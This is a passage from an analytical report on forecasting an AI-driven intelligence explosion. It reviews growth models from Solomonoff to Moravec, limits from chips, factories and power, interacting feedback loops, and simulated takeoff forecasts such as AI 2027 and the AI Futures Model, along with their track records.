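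He did not expect infinity, but thought the community could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. We can work out what that would take, because the two equations together imply

x = 1 + A(c² − 1) ÷ 2R

With c at 100 and R at 0.1, the amount of computing a dollar buys has to grow about 8,700-fold in 11 years. That is 13 doublings, which would have taken 52 years at the old pace. Solomonoff acknowledged that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that technologies not yet discovered would continue it.

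### Moravec's versions and Kurzweil's doubt

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) tested how much the explosion depends on the choice of equations. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, speed becomes infinite in a finite time, whether or not people also contribute.

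Moravec admitted that his first assumption was too optimistic. New knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. If total computing power only rises in proportion to knowledge W, growth is merely exponential. But suppose each computer's power rises in proportion to knowledge and the number of computers does too. Total computing power then rises with W², which gives

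dW/dt = W² + 1, so W = tan(t)

and W reaches infinity when t is about 1.57. Better computers alone would produce exponential growth in this model, as would more computers alone, but the two together produce an explosion. At first the difference is invisible. When t is 1, W is 1.6 in the explosive case and 1.7 in the exponential one. By the time t is 1.5, the explosive case is four times as high.

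Moravec's later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), shows that knowledge can take a very long time to become infinite if its rate of growth is proportional to knowledge raised to a power only slightly above one. With an exponent of 1 + 1/n, the time required is proportional to n. If knowledge starts at a pace that would double it every two years, it becomes infinite after about three years with an exponent of 2, after 29 years with 1.1, and after 289 years with 1.01.

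The futurist Ray Kurzweil doubted that real growth had an exponent above one. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) quotes an exchange with Moravec in which Kurzweil compared knowledge to a network whose value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. Growth would then be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. According to Ord, Kurzweil found it hard to see how we could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". The world's finiteness is a good reason to expect the equations to fail eventually, but we can't infer from it how far computing could get first.

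Hal Finney, a programmer, made a more practical objection in a message that Hanson (1999) quotes in *Re*. He thought knowledge was unlikely to keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and coordinating more computers and people would waste effort. Solomonoff had argued the opposite about coordination. He expected one large machine to be much more productive than separate researchers with the same total capacity, because its parts could share all their information, whereas people have to put their ideas into words.

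Sandberg found that models with even slightly increasing returns usually produce explosive growth. That many such models exist is therefore weak evidence that an explosion will happen, and the returns have to be estimated from data.

### How much research each doubling takes

Progress in chips has an unusually long record. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimated that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. People often cite this as evidence that technological progress is slowing, and it contradicts Solomonoff's assumption that a doubling always takes the same amount of work.

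But between 1971 and 2014, density doubled about 21 times, while the 18-fold increase in research effort amounts to only a little more than four doublings. Each doubling of density took only about 14% more effort than the one before. The returns to research, r, were therefore about 5, compared with estimates of around 1 or 2 for AI software.

We can put that figure into the simplified Solomonoff series. If the AI workforce doubles with each doubling of chip performance and the work required grows by 14%, each doubling takes 57% as long as the last instead of 50%. If the first doubling takes two years, the total converges to 4.7 years instead of four. If researchers also duplicate some of one another's work, with λ at 0.7, it converges to a little over six. The growing amount of research required would delay this explosion but not prevent it.

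An r of 5 is probably too high for a laboratory that wants more computing per dollar. Solomonoff's halving time of four years would have produced only half as many doublings over the same period, which gives an r of about 2.6. Chipmakers also kept building more expensive factories as they hired more researchers. If progress depended on those factories, r would be lower for an AI workforce limited to the old ones. Even from 2.6, though, r would have to fall by more than 60% to drop below one.

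### Atoms and factory time

Miniaturisation can't continue for many more doublings. A component 15 nanometres long, roughly the length of a transistor's gate in a leading chip, spans about 64 silicon atoms. It could halve in length only six times before it was one atom long. Each halving in length and width fits four times as many components into the same area, so six halvings would bring 12 doublings of density, about as many as Solomonoff's hundredfold expansion requires. Real transistors would stop working long before then. Computing per dollar could still improve after density reaches its limit, because engineers can also stack components, cut the energy each calculation uses and specialise the circuits. Ord adds that even the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, but going further would require a new kind of hardware.

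Time is a tighter limit. In the series that converges at four years, the fourth doubling takes three months and the fifth takes six weeks. A leading factory takes about three months to process a wafer, the disc of silicon that is cut into chips, so the fifth generation would have to be finished in half that time.

Suppose instead that no generation of chips can take less than a year, however quickly AI designs it. The first doubling then takes two years and each later one takes a year. After ten years, chips are 512 times as good, compared with 32 times at the old pace. Progress is much faster, but it settles into exponential growth, as Ord expects when generation time stops shrinking.

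Some chip generations would take much longer. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Ord estimates that designing a successor to this technology would take decades. AI could shorten the research, but engineers would still have to build and test physical prototypes, then equip factories with the new machines.

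### Factories, memory and power

The second hardware loop doesn't require new inventions, because a company can copy a factory that already works. But building the copy takes years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and began volume production there in late 2024.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, a figure cited in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a 2026 column by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. Computing power can grow faster than chipmakers can build factories for a while, because better chips provide more computing power from the same factory space and because chipmakers can switch existing factories from other products to AI chips. Switching can no longer add to growth once the existing factories make only AI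 chips.

Computing that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year. If the computing available from each unit of factory space, each watt and each dollar doubles every two years, AI needs 2.3 times as much factory space, power and money every year. The table shows how long that could continue if the total supply of each stayed the same. AI's starting shares are only illustrative.

| Resource | AI's share at the start | Time until AI needs all of it |
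|---|---|---|
| Advanced factory capacity | 10% | 2.7 years |
| World economic output | 1% | 5.5 years |
| World electricity | 0.5% | 6.3 years |

Doubling or halving a starting share changes the result by less than ten months. The present pace can therefore last only a few years unless the supply of these resources also grows very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues also list power, capital and the growth of the wider economy among the possible limits on computing.

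The shortages also interact. An AI chip needs stacks of fast memory beside its processor, and most of this memory comes from three companies with their own factories. If output of processors rises by 50% in a year, memory by 20% and power for new data centres by 30%, the number of complete working systems can rise by only about 20%. Money spent on the extra processors and power is wasted until memory output catches up.

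Some stages of the expansion also have to happen in order. If ASML is already working at full capacity, it has to enlarge its own production before it can equip more factories, and those factories have to start making chips before anyone can fill more data centres. An AI that managed each stage perfectly could overlap some of this work and avoid mistakes, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set. AI would speed up this loop most if it could direct robots to do the building, or get more chips out of existing machines.

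### Paying for chips with AI

More computing power lets an AI company serve more customers or train better models. The company can then spend the extra revenue on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model of self-improvement and note that higher output can also pay for data collection.

How fast a company can add computing power depends on how much its chips earn. Suppose a company earns 60 cents a year, after running costs, on each dollar's worth of chips, spends all of it on new chips, and loses a fifth of its old chips to wear each year. The value of its chips then grows by 40% a year. If each dollar also buys 41% more computing every year, the amount of computing the company buys doubles about once a year. For that amount to double every seven months, the company would also need outside money. Better models could raise the 60-cent return, and competition between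 AI companies could lower it.

This loop can run without AI doing any research. In a 1998 model that Sandberg describes, the economist Robin Hanson supposed that machines able to replace human workers keep getting cheaper. Once they cost less than people, companies can manufacture as many workers as they need, whereas a human worker takes decades to grow up and train. In the model, the economy then grows at least ten times as fast as today, doubling in months, even though technology improves no faster than before. Wages fall along with the price of the machines.

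In another of Hanson's models, impatience limits investment today because people save only if the return makes waiting worthwhile. If returns became high enough, people would save nearly everything, and only their total wealth would limit investment. Hanson guessed that this might happen around 2150 if past trends continued. Very profitable AI would bring the change sooner, but people who doubted that the profits would last might still refuse to invest.

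### How weak loops add up

Better software, better chips and higher output all increase the amount of work AI can do, so each loop strengthens the others. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the links within a loop to get its strength, as before, then add the strengths of the separate loops.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek built this idea into a model of the whole economy. In their model, growth becomes explosive if every dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar in output. Whether that happens depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research gets harder in each field, and the share of tasks that AI has taken over.

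A simplified model shows why the loops depend on each other. In this model, the amount of AI labour equals software quality × chip quality × money spent on chips. If AI does a tenth of the tasks in a sector, 1% more AI labour raises the sector's total effort by 0.1%. Suppose that, in the long run, 1% more effort improves chips by 5%, in line with the density data, improves software by 1%, and raises economic output by 1%. Each loop's strength is the further percentage increase in AI labour that an initial 1% increase eventually produces.

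| Loop | Strength if AI does 10% of tasks | Strength if AI does 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Better software | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| More output, which buys more chips | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| All three together | 0.70 | 1.05 |

None of the loops reaches 1 in either column, so each would fade if it ran alone. Together they pass 1 when AI does about 14% of the tasks. In Davidson and colleagues' full model, where AI also helps with research in the rest of the economy, the threshold is 13% if AI takes over the same share of tasks everywhere.

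They also find that automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in goods production (five times, based on the simplified table). The effect is larger in chip research because its returns have diminished so slowly. The effects of automation grow steeply near the threshold. Automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate, and automating another five percentage points makes growth explosive.

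The 13% threshold applies to every sector, including the factories, so it can't be compared directly with the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that Claude led in August, which was one company's work on software. Crossing the threshold wouldn't produce an immediate explosion, because just above it, output could take many decades to go to infinity. In one illustrative calculation with software research fully automated and a little automation everywhere else, output goes to infinity in less than six years.

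Both results assume that the elasticity of substitution between human and automated tasks (σ) is one, so that extra work by AI can always make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues don't believe this, because they think bottlenecks matter. They cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which more AI labour becomes less and less useful while the human tasks stay scarce, so growth speeds up for a time and then trails off. Davidson and colleagues reply that AI could take over new tasks fast enough to offset this. That is possible, but the question is then how quickly AI will learn the remaining tasks, which is much harder to answer than whether it can do 13% of them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat 13% as a forecast of when growth will take off.

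### Slow loops after fast ones

The usual objection to a hardware-driven takeoff is that it would be slow and easy to see. A new chip factory takes years to build, needs machines from a single supplier, and uses enough electricity that the local power company has to plan for it, whereas a laboratory can install a better algorithm overnight without telling anyone. Governments would have time to block the expansion by refusing permits or restricting exports. Growth that takes six years also isn't a fast takeoff by the definition used here.

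This objection is strong against a takeoff that starts with hardware, but weaker against one that starts with software. Before software improvements ran out, they could give a laboratory a huge AI workforce, which could then work on chips. In the simplified table, removing the software loop raises the share of tasks that AI has to do from 14% to only 17%. If AI did all the research on chips, the chip loop would have a strength of 5 and could keep accelerating without the other two loops until physical limits or construction times stopped it.

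The hardware stage would still be slower than the software stage. If the world's computing power doubled every year after software stopped improving, another thousandfold increase would take ten years. If software stopped improving when AI was near human ability, further progress would depend on making more and better chips, and people would have years to respond. But if software kept improving until AI was far above human ability, the takeoff would be over before the first new factory opened.

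The visibility of new factories also helps only if people can tell why they were built. Companies were already building data centres very quickly before AI did much of the work, so a new factory looks the same whether it results from investors' money or the feedback loop. A fall in the time needed to build and equip a factory would be a better sign, since money alone has not shortened that time quickly.

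## Simulated takeoffs and their record

A forecast of a whole takeoff needs a number for every part of the process, including how much AI speeds up research, how fast ideas get harder to find and how far software can improve. Forecasters usually connect the parts with equations and choose a range for each number they don't know. Most of the disagreement is about these ranges. Forecasters run the equations thousands of times on values drawn from the ranges, and the spread of results is the forecast.

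### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Tom Davidson built an influential early model of this kind in 2023. He measured takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could do all of them. The model tracks effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and works roughly like this:

1. Companies spend more on chips, chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, so effective compute rises.
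2. With more effective compute, AI takes over more tasks, including some in chip and software research.
3. Automation speeds up that research and raises economic output, which pays for more chips.
4. The cycle repeats until AI does every task.

Davidson's median estimate was about three years. The estimate depends most on how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do a fifth of them. If the gap is 10,000-fold and effective compute grows tenfold a year, AI crosses it in four years. If partial automation doubles the pace of growth after two years, crossing it takes three years in total. Nobody can measure the gap in advance, because that would require knowing how much effective compute the last tasks need.

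### After full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, covers a narrower question in more detail. Its scenario starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which gives it 900 times as much research labour. The stock of chips stays fixed from then on, and three inputs largely determine the outcome.

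| Input | Range | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times, median 8 | Surveys of researchers, lists of possible gains, a simple economic model |
| Returns to research (r), allowing for limited compute | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 | Past software progress, adjusted by judgement |
| How much more efficient software can get | 10⁶ to 10¹⁶ times | A comparison with human learning, plus guesswork |

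The initial speed-up sets how long the first doubling of software takes, and r determines whether later doublings get shorter or longer. The model lowers r by a fixed amount with every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software can't improve further.

Davidson and Houlden measure their results in years of AI progress at the recent rate, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to compute. With chips fixed, software has to supply all of the progress, so fitting three years of it into one requires software to improve six times as fast as it did recently. The table compares their results with the odds if the initial speed-up continued unchanged, with no feedback and no limits.

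| Result | Probability in the model | Probability if the initial speed-up never changed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years of progress in 1 year | about 60% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in 1 year | about 20% | 17% |
| At least 3 years in 4 months | about 40% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in 4 months | about 10% | 0% |

Over a full year, the feedback loop hardly changes the odds, presumably because the runs that accelerate roughly balance those that slow down. It matters much more for the four-month results. In the central case, r starts at 1.2 and software can improve by a factor of 10¹⁰, or about 33 doublings. The loop's effect is modest because r falls to one after about six doublings, by which time the pace has risen by at most about half.

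The one-year figures depend mainly on the initial speed-up, and there is little evidence for its size. Five AI researchers estimated how much 900 times the labour would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times and averaged about 5. When they estimated the separate sources of speed-up, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden double such figures to get the effect on software alone.

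They also assume that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is one. If σ were 0.5 and the two inputs had equal weights, the speed-up would be at or below the bottom of their range. Making three years of progress in one year would then require an unusually strong feedback loop.

### AI 2027 and its milestones

In April 2025, a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, a member of the group, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. They preferred specific events to vague ones, even when a particular event was unlikely.

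*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gives the calculation behind the second half of the story. It starts with a superhuman coder, an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best engineer, but faster and in many copies. For each later milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would take to reach it without AI help or extra training compute, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

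| Milestone | Speed-up of software progress | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence in every field | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

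The superhuman coder makes coding about 100 times faster but research only five times faster, because people still have to choose experiments and wait for them to finish. If the speed-up then rises smoothly from each milestone to the next, the four years of human research shrink to about five months, the 19 years to about three and a half months, and the 95 years to about two months, for a total of 118 years of research in roughly ten months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own median estimate was about a year.

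If every speed-up were a fifth as large, the same sequence would take more than four years. The estimates of human research time are even less certain, though the story's tight schedule barely reflects this. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

Forethought gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median forecast. The two forecasts start with similar speed-ups, 8-fold in Forethought's and 5-fold in Kokotajlo and Lifland's. They differ mostly in what follows, because Kokotajlo and Lifland's speed-up grows another 400-fold by the end of their forecast.

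### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, now called the AI Futures Project, replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which simulates the whole path from existing AI to superintelligence. In the model, human and AI coders supply coding labour, which along with available chips determines how many experiments a company can run. "Research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments, determines how much the company learns from them. The resulting software improvements make the AI better at both coding and choosing experiments.

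The main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The new model put this milestone years later than *AI 2027* did, mainly because it was built on the assumption that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median forecast became late 2029. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it earlier, to mid-2028.

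At first the model used METR's time horizons to estimate when an automated coder would arrive. But nobody knows what horizon such a coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, on coding uplift (how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers). The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate.

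Kokotajlo guessed that uplift was 2, that uplift minus one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff believed in April, the date becomes September 2027. If it was 1.04, close to the estimate for new recruits in METR's trial with programmers, the date becomes spring 2030. The forecast therefore varies by more than two and a half years depending on how much AI was helping programmers in August 2026.

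The August version also accounted for the training time of new models, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. The three forecasters thought their dates had become slightly earlier and somewhat more reliable.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts within three months, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They took METR's November assessment of Anthropic to mean that AI was making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speedup by November. All the forecasters now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at nearly all cognitive work would arrive before 2028.

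Lifland and colleagues calculated a new date using only the simulated histories in which AI's contribution reached 1.7 by November. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new data if the model is sound. But fewer than one history in 25 met the condition, even with the most aggressive inputs, which is also a reason to suspect the model. The team looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

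### How the predictions have done

*AI 2027* is the easiest of these forecasts to check because it gives dates for so many events. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a review from autumn 2025, found that its predictions for the middle of that year had come true about a month late. The table adds later results, including the speed-up that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected for 2026.

| Forecast | Outcome |
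|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: overall pace of progress | About 70% to 90% of the predicted pace by August 2026, according to its own forecasters |
| *AI 2027*: China's government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| *AI 2027*: Chinese models are about six months behind | About four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index |
| Cotra, January 2026: time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | At least 16 hours by April's best model, the most METR's tasks could reliably measure |
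| Greenblatt: AI speeds up progress 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, as Mowshowitz reports | About 1.7 times at Anthropic by November, if METR is right |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026: less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November | The same estimate of 1.7 |

Davidson and Houlden's forecast isn't in the table because it begins at full automation, so nobody can test its main results yet.

By November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, although the same measure had been well behind in August. The actual speed-up is unlikely to have changed that much in three months. Most of the difference came from METR's report, which replaced guesses about uplift with an estimate of the overall pace. METR found a 1.4-fold acceleration when it included other developers' models. If we credit AI with 80% of that increase, as METR did for Anthropic,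 AI's contribution falls to about 1.3-fold, which is within Greenblatt's range. The size of the forecasting error therefore depends on which of METR's estimates is most accurate.

### What forecasters expected

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and ten "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

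The typical expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the typical superforecaster gave it 8%. When they assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the gap almost closed, at 20.5% and 18%. When they assumed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought the acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

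The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the consequences. The questions covered a halving or doubling of world energy use in one year and disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The disagreement remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects.

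Eighteen people are too few to represent either group, and on several questions individual answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. The superforecasters' recent record on AI is also poor. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to raise the 8% figure. But Todd's comparison covered a period of fairly steady progress, so it is not a reason to assume that company leaders will also be nearly right about a takeoff.

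### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra made the most dramatic forecast of late 2026 without using a simulation. She argued that if AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, better AI will speed them up further and the gains could compound. Superintelligence would arrive within a year, by what she called a "naive extrapolation".

How much progress the next year brings depends on whether the speedup compounds. If the pace stays at twice its old level, the year brings two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again over the year, the total is 2.9 years' worth. If it doubles every three months, the total is nearly 11. One observed doubling isn't enough to tell which case applies. The feedback loop also appeared to be only about half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

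The extrapolation has some support. METR saw no significant bottleneck over the following 12 months, and the AI Futures Project's simple methods also gave dates of 2027 or 2028 for automated research. Several of those methods use the same data from Anthropic, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, stressed that the tenfold figure could be far too high or far too low.

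Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, examined which links in the loop the new evidence supports. He concluded that each gain in capability adds much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can make up for scarce compute. A doubled pace counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but it is compatible with a chip shortage that caps the speed-up at several times today's pace. He judged an intelligence explosion more likely than before, but far from inevitable.

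Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the last step. METR studied the automation of AI research, which many people with longer timelines accept may come soon. They expect broad superintelligence to take longer because it requires data from other fields, and METR's evidence doesn't address that argument. Tadepalli also repeated that extra compute for experiments probably caused part of the acceleration.

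In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting to noisy data. Small errors in the rate of acceleration produce large errors in the date. He also reported that Paul Christiano, long the main defender of gradual takeoff, now thought AI could take over within six to twelve months. This is consistent with Christiano's earlier argument, under which a continuous takeoff could still be very fast.

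### Precise answers from guessed inputs

Critics of the AI Futures Project's 2025 models objected that the equations mostly reproduced what the forecasters already believed. They argued that someone who did not expect an explosion would reject the inputs and learn nothing from the output. Lifland accepted some of the detailed criticisms and agreed to change the write-up.

The forecasters largely concede the general point. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a warning that their takeoff forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", and argued that this is unavoidable because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Davidson and Houlden list "garbage in, garbage out" among the limitations of their own model and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

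This defence is partly fair. Anyone who plans for the next few years relies on some guess about these quantities, and writing the guesses down lets other people change them. People could find the weak points in these models because the forecasters published their inputs and, in some cases, tools for trying different ones. But a simulation can make a guess look better supported than it is. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that three methods gave nearly the same date for an automated coder. He had chosen the inputs for all three, and the forecasters acknowledged that they might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views.

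The forecasters also adjust the results by hand. The August model, with Brendan Halstead's inputs, gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered it to 60%. He also made a quarter of the simulated takeoffs last at least six months, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. Both changes are sensible, but they make the final probabilities a person's opinion informed by a model.

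### The inputs that matter most

Much of the disagreement about the timeline after coding is automated is about research taste. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's November model to split research taste into two skills: predicting which small experiments will still work at full scale, and telling whether a better score reflects something of real value. AI can practise the first because the larger experiment eventually shows whether the prediction was right, but the second often has no clear answer to learn from.

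In the AI Futures Project's model, AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin kept that rate for predicting experiments but assumed only half a standard deviation for judging real value. With that change, AI that beats top experts at nearly everything arrives in February 2029, compared with June 2027 if both skills improve at the faster rate. The 20-month difference comes from one input that nobody has measured well, and the lower rate is also a guess. METR found that models were weaker at judgement than at coding, which supports a lower rate for judging real value but doesn't show how much lower.

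The supply of experiments matters at least as much for the speed of the takeoff itself. Davidson and Houlden's eightfold initial speed-up is possible if σ is one, but not if it is 0.5. Davidson has a similar doubt about algorithmic advances that work only at larger training scales. Anthropic's experience can't settle either question, because its compute was growing throughout.
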